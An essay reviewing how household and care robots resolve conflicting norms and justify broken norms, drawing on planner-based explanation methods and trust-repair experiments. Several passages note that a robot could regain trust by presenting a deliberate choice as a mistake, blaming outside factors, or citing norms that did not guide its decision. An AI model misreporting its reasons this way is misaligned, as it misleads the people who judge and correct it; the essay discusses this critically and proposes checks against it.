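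A second test suggests that the system depends heavily on good evidence. Zhang et al. tested the language model on six scenes, with and without written reports from imagined connected devices. It identified the right problem in 58 of 60 trials with the reports and in 10 of 60 without them. But some reports nearly stated the answer. In the television scene, they indicated that the parent's and child's requests conflicted, so the model did not have to discover this itself.

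The fixed order also ranks only types of problem, so it cannot choose between two norms of the same type, such as telling the truth and keeping a secret. The language model can also influence the outcome by how it classifies a problem. If it classifies the patient's untreated pain as a safety problem, pain relief comes before the rule about permission, but if it classifies giving medication without supervision as the safety problem, the rule comes first. Someone inspecting the system may therefore not be able to predict what the robot would do from the order of priorities alone.

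A designer could avoid this by having the language model propose individual norms and letting a planner such as NCR weigh them. However, the planner would also apply any wrong norms it was given. In *NormAct*, NormPredictor identified the relevant norm in 67.3% of scenes, so in about a third of scenes it would have given such a planner a misleading norm or nothing useful.

The residents could catch some of these mistakes by reading the suggested norms before the robot adopts them. A program that checks rules for conflicts could show them where a new norm clashes with an old one. For example, if the model suggests "never enter a closed bedroom" and the robot already has a norm to help anyone who calls out, the program could show a case in which someone falls in a closed bedroom and calls out. The residents could then add an exception before such a case arises.

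## How can a robot justify the norm it broke?

Suppose someone is walking around the house on the phone when a robot interrupts to warn them about broken glass in the next room. The robot has probably resolved its norm conflict well, because a short interruption matters much less than a cut foot. But it has still broken the norm against interrupting, and on Goble's view an outweighed obligation remains an obligation. The person at the other end of the line doesn't know about the glass, so they may well find the robot rude and blame it for interrupting.

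In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, Malle describes how people negotiate moral criticism through justifications, excuses and apologies. A justification gives a good reason for the act, such as that it served a more important norm. An excuse reduces the agent's responsibility, for example by saying that the robot's speaker switched on by itself. An apology admits fault. An excuse would be false here because the robot chose to speak. The robot needs a justification, and perhaps also an apology to the caller.

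### Comparing the plan with an alternative

In *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020) show how a robot that plans with LTL norms can answer a "why" question. Their planner resembles NCR, with two main differences. Breaking a norm adds a penalty equal to its weight only once, however long the violation lasts. Norms can also have different priorities, and the planner uses weights only to compare norms of the same priority, as in the mix of ranking and weighting described earlier.

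The user asks "Why ψ?", where ψ is an LTL statement about what the robot did. The robot then works through four steps:

1. It checks that ψ is true. If not, it corrects the question.
2. It looks for any possible plan that would have made ψ false. If there is none, it answers that the alternative was impossible.
3. If there is such a plan, it adds "not ψ" to its norms, at a higher priority than all the others, and plans again. This gives the best plan it could have followed without doing what the user is asking about.
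4. It compares the norms that the two plans break.

In one example, a robot goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it can afford only one. It could leave with both by stealing one, but its norm against stealing has a higher priority than its norm to bring back everything, so it buys only the glasses. If the user asks why it didn't leave with everything, the robot replies that it could have, but only by breaking more important rules. If the user asks further questions, the robot explains that the alternative was to pick up both items and pay only for the watch, which would have violated the norm against stealing.

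*Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes how the robot turns these results into English by translating each formula into a clause and putting the clause into a template. The robot can also admit that a choice was arbitrary. If the user asks why it bought the glasses, it says that it could have bought the watch instead without breaking more important rules.

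An answer from the second step can be unhelpful. If the supervisor asked the care robot why it had not obtained permission, the robot would say only that this was impossible. The supervisor would want to know that the connection was down, but the method does not identify what made the alternative impossible.

### The interrupted phone call

The same steps can justify interrupting the call. The method requires outcomes to be certain, so this example assumes that the person will step on the glass before the call ends unless the robot warns them or removes it, and that vacuuming the glass will damage the robot. The norms have equal priority and the same weights as in the vacuum cleaner simulation. The cleaning norm requires the glass to be gone eventually.

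| Plan | Norms the robot breaks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt the call and leave the glass | Not interrupting, cleaning | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| Keep quiet and vacuum the glass | The robot's own safety | 200 |
| Keep quiet and leave the glass | Human safety, cleaning | 40,000 + 1 = 40,001 |

The robot interrupts the person's phone call, and the person asks why. Here ψ is F(phone ∧ speak), meaning that at some time the robot spoke while the person was on the phone. This is true, and the robot could have avoided speaking then, so the robot adds G ¬(phone ∧ speak) at the highest priority and plans again. That rules out the first plan in the table. The best remaining plan is to vacuum the glass, which breaks the norm about the robot's own safety.

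The robot would therefore say, "I could have avoided interrupting your call, but that would have broken more important rules." If the person asked how that would have been worse, it would add that damaging itself is worse than interrupting a call and leaving glass on the floor.

This answer is accurate but sounds selfish. The robot interrupted to protect the person, but it mentions only its own safety because the best quiet plan, vacuuming the glass, would also have protected the person. To hear about the injury, the person would have to ask why the robot did not keep quiet and leave the glass alone. The robot would then have to exclude vacuuming too, and the only plan left in the table injures the person.

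Uncertainty makes justification harder. In the original simulation, the person may or may not walk into the room with the glass, so keeping quiet could lead to many outcomes, including some in which nobody gets hurt. A robot would have to justify the interruption by the risk, even if the person later said they had never intended to enter the room. Kasenberg and colleagues leave open how a robot should explain such cases, or a bad outcome caused by chance. Like NCR, their method scales badly with the number of norms, which is a problem for a robot that has to answer while the person waits.

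### Do justifications restore trust?

In the 2019 paper, Kasenberg and colleagues tested the shopping dialogues on 89 people recruited online. One group read the robot's full answers. Another read vague, handwritten answers such as "The alternative would have broken more important rules." A third read answers that had the same content as the full ones but used crudely translated formulas such as "For every thing, eventually leave the store and holding thing".

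People who read the full answers found the robot easier to understand than either other group did, and said they had a better idea of how it made decisions. They also trusted its ability to obey norms more than the group that read the crude translations did (p = 0.004). Their trust was not significantly different from that of the group that read the vague answers (p = 0.06), although the paper describes its hypothesis about trust as confirmed. Every group received some kind of answer, and the worst thing the robot did was fail to bring home a watch, so the experiment can't show whether a justification reduces blame when a robot has wronged somebody.

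*Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) reports a more demanding test. After participants encountered a hazard, their human or robot partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk. The error explanation repaired every dimension of trustworthiness, while the choice explanation repaired people's view of the partner's ability but not of its benevolence or integrity. The results were the same for human and robot partners.

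Of the two explanations, the one about a choice is closer to a justification because it names the goal that took priority. It may have worked poorly because people objected to putting the mission before safety. The robot that interrupts a call puts safety first, so people might accept its justification more readily, but the experiment did not include a case like that.

The results also create a bad incentive, because a robot could regain more trust by presenting a deliberate choice as a mistake. Blaming circumstances might work too. *When Robots Say No* (2025) summarises a study in which Bai and Chen compared explanations for a robot's failures in a navigation task. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed external factors and least when it blamed its own integrity.

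The kind of reason a robot gives may have little effect on how people judge it. In *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots’ (Im)Moral Behaviors*, a robot explained morally ambiguous behaviour by saying that it was advancing itself, advancing others, or doing what was good, logical or normal. The explanation made no significant difference when people watched the robot on video. When people met it in person, they held it less responsible if it appealed to what was normal, but only for behaviour related to liberty or oppression. Their trust in it did not change significantly.

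A reason can also reduce trust if it sounds implausible coming from a robot. Vonasch and colleagues studied an agent that offered people a cookie and $2, explaining that it had already eaten cookies with friends. People found this implausible from a robot, though not from a human. The implausible explanation made them suspect hidden drawbacks, trust the robot less and accept the offer less often. A household robot should probably say that the glass could have cut someone's foot, rather than that it was worried.

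The timing of a justification may also matter. *When Robots Say No* describes an earlier study of a simulated emergency, in which fewer people followed a robot out of a building if it tried to repair their trust after a violation instead of during it. The robot in the phone example can easily give its reason while it interrupts, because the warning about the glass is also the justification.

After some violations, a robot should do more than explain itself. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) reports an online experiment in which a robot repeatedly broke people's trust during a shared task and sent a message after each violation to try to restore that trust. Moral violations damaged moral trust more than other violations did. Compensation was the most effective repair, increasing trust and willingness to work with the robot again and reducing discomfort. For example, a robot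 that interrupted a call could compensate by offering to ring the caller back and explain.

### Words that weaken a norm

A robot can also give people the wrong idea about its norms without trying to justify anything. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, consider a robot told to punch Sean. The robot knows two people with that name, so it asks, "Would you like me to punch Sean McColl or Sean Bailey?" The question implies that it is willing to punch one of them.

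This can happen even if the robot would never hit anyone. Existing systems typically ask for clarification as soon as they find an ambiguity, before working out what the speaker wants or whether it is permissible. If the robot later refuses to punch Sean Bailey, it still hasn't ruled out punching Sean McColl.

Jackson and Williams tested the effect with videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, in a laboratory with two computers. All 58 participants first watched a video in which the robot mentioned that an experiment was running on one of the computers. They then rated, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible), how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer and how permissible they thought the robot believed it to be. Most participants considered knocking over a computer clearly wrong.

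Half of the participants then watched a person ask the robot to inspect "the computer", and the other half watched the person ask it to knock the computer over. In both videos, the robot asked which computer the person meant. Everyone then answered the same two questions again.

The ratings rose more in the group that heard the request to knock over a computer, by about one standard deviation on each question. These participants became more likely to think that the robot saw nothing wrong with the act and to find it acceptable themselves. For their own views, the Bayes factor was about 310, meaning the data were about 310 times as probable if there was an effect as if there was none. The size of the effect is less certain, with a 95% credible interval from about 0.5 to 1.6 standard deviations.

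However, the experiment can't separate the effect of the robot's question from the effect of the request that prompted it. Only one group heard a person ask for a computer to be knocked over, and a colleague's calm request might be enough to make this seem acceptable. Jackson and Williams acknowledge this. A third video, in which the robot refuses the same request, would help show how much the robot's words matter. The study measured opinions immediately after a ten-second video, so it doesn't show how long the change lasts or whether it affects what people do.

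They suggest that a robot could respond to such a request by questioning it ("Do you really want me to knock over a computer?"), refusing, or telling the person that the request is wrong. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, study how a robot should reject a command it both must not and cannot carry out. If the robot mentions only that it can't, it may seem willing to try.

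The method for answering "why" questions checks whether an alternative was possible before it checks the norms. Suppose a watch is in a locked case and someone asks a shopping robot why it didn't take the watch without paying. The robot would reply only that this was impossible, and a listener might conclude that it would have stolen a watch from an open shelf. The robot could avoid giving this impression by also checking whether the alternative would have broken a norm.

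Justifications might weaken norms in a similar way. If a robot says that interrupting the call was fine, people may conclude that it sees nothing wrong with interruptions. A safer justification would be that the robot should not normally interrupt, but someone was about to get hurt.

### When a good justification defends a bad choice

A language model could write a persuasive justification for almost anything a robot did, even a bad choice. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021) argue in *Explaining in Time* that a robot's explanation has to describe how it actually reached its decision. They call it "crass and manipulative" for a robot to cite norms that do not guide its behaviour.

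One of their examples is a delivery robot in Pittsburgh that waited on the ramp between pavement and road for a crossing light, blocking a student in a wheelchair. The robot had no concept of a norm against blocking people. If it had apologised for being in the way, the student might have expected it to move the next time, but nothing in its program would have made it do so. Scheutz and Little make a related objection to robots that learn acceptable behaviour without learning norms. Such a robot cannot give a genuine explanation of why it broke a norm, because it has no norm to refer to.

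A robot that computes its justification from its own planner avoids citing norms it doesn't have. But it can still leave out a norm that affected its decision, as the phone example shows. A designer could find such omissions by removing one norm at a time and rerunning the planner. Without the norm about human safety, the robot would keep quiet and leave the glass. Without the norm about its own safety, it would keep quiet and vacuum. Without the cleaning norm, it would still interrupt. The decision to interrupt therefore depended on both safety norms, and a better justification would mention both: "You were about to step on broken glass, and I couldn't clear it without damaging myself."

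If a language model makes the wording more natural, a designer could restrict it to the norms that pass this test. People could also check the robot's account of events against a recording. For each norm that a plan breaks, the 2020 method finds the smallest set of facts that proves the violation, each with its time step. For the interruption, these facts are that the person was on the phone at a certain step and that the robot spoke at that step. The robot does not yet include these facts in its answers, but it could provide them for this check.

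Neither check shows whether the robot has the right priorities. The method assumes that the robot followed the best plan according to its own norms and weights, so it never shows that the alternative would have been better. If a designer ranks permission above pain relief, the care robot will truthfully explain that giving the painkiller would have broken a more important rule. The family needs to hear which two norms the robot compared before they can object to the ranking and ask someone to change it.

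Trust ratings alone are a poor measure of a justification, because an accurate account of a bad choice ought to make people trust the robot less. Researchers could compare a robot that resolves a conflict well with one that resolves it badly, giving both equally fluent justifications. If people trusted the two robots equally, the justifications would be reassuring them without helping them judge the choice.
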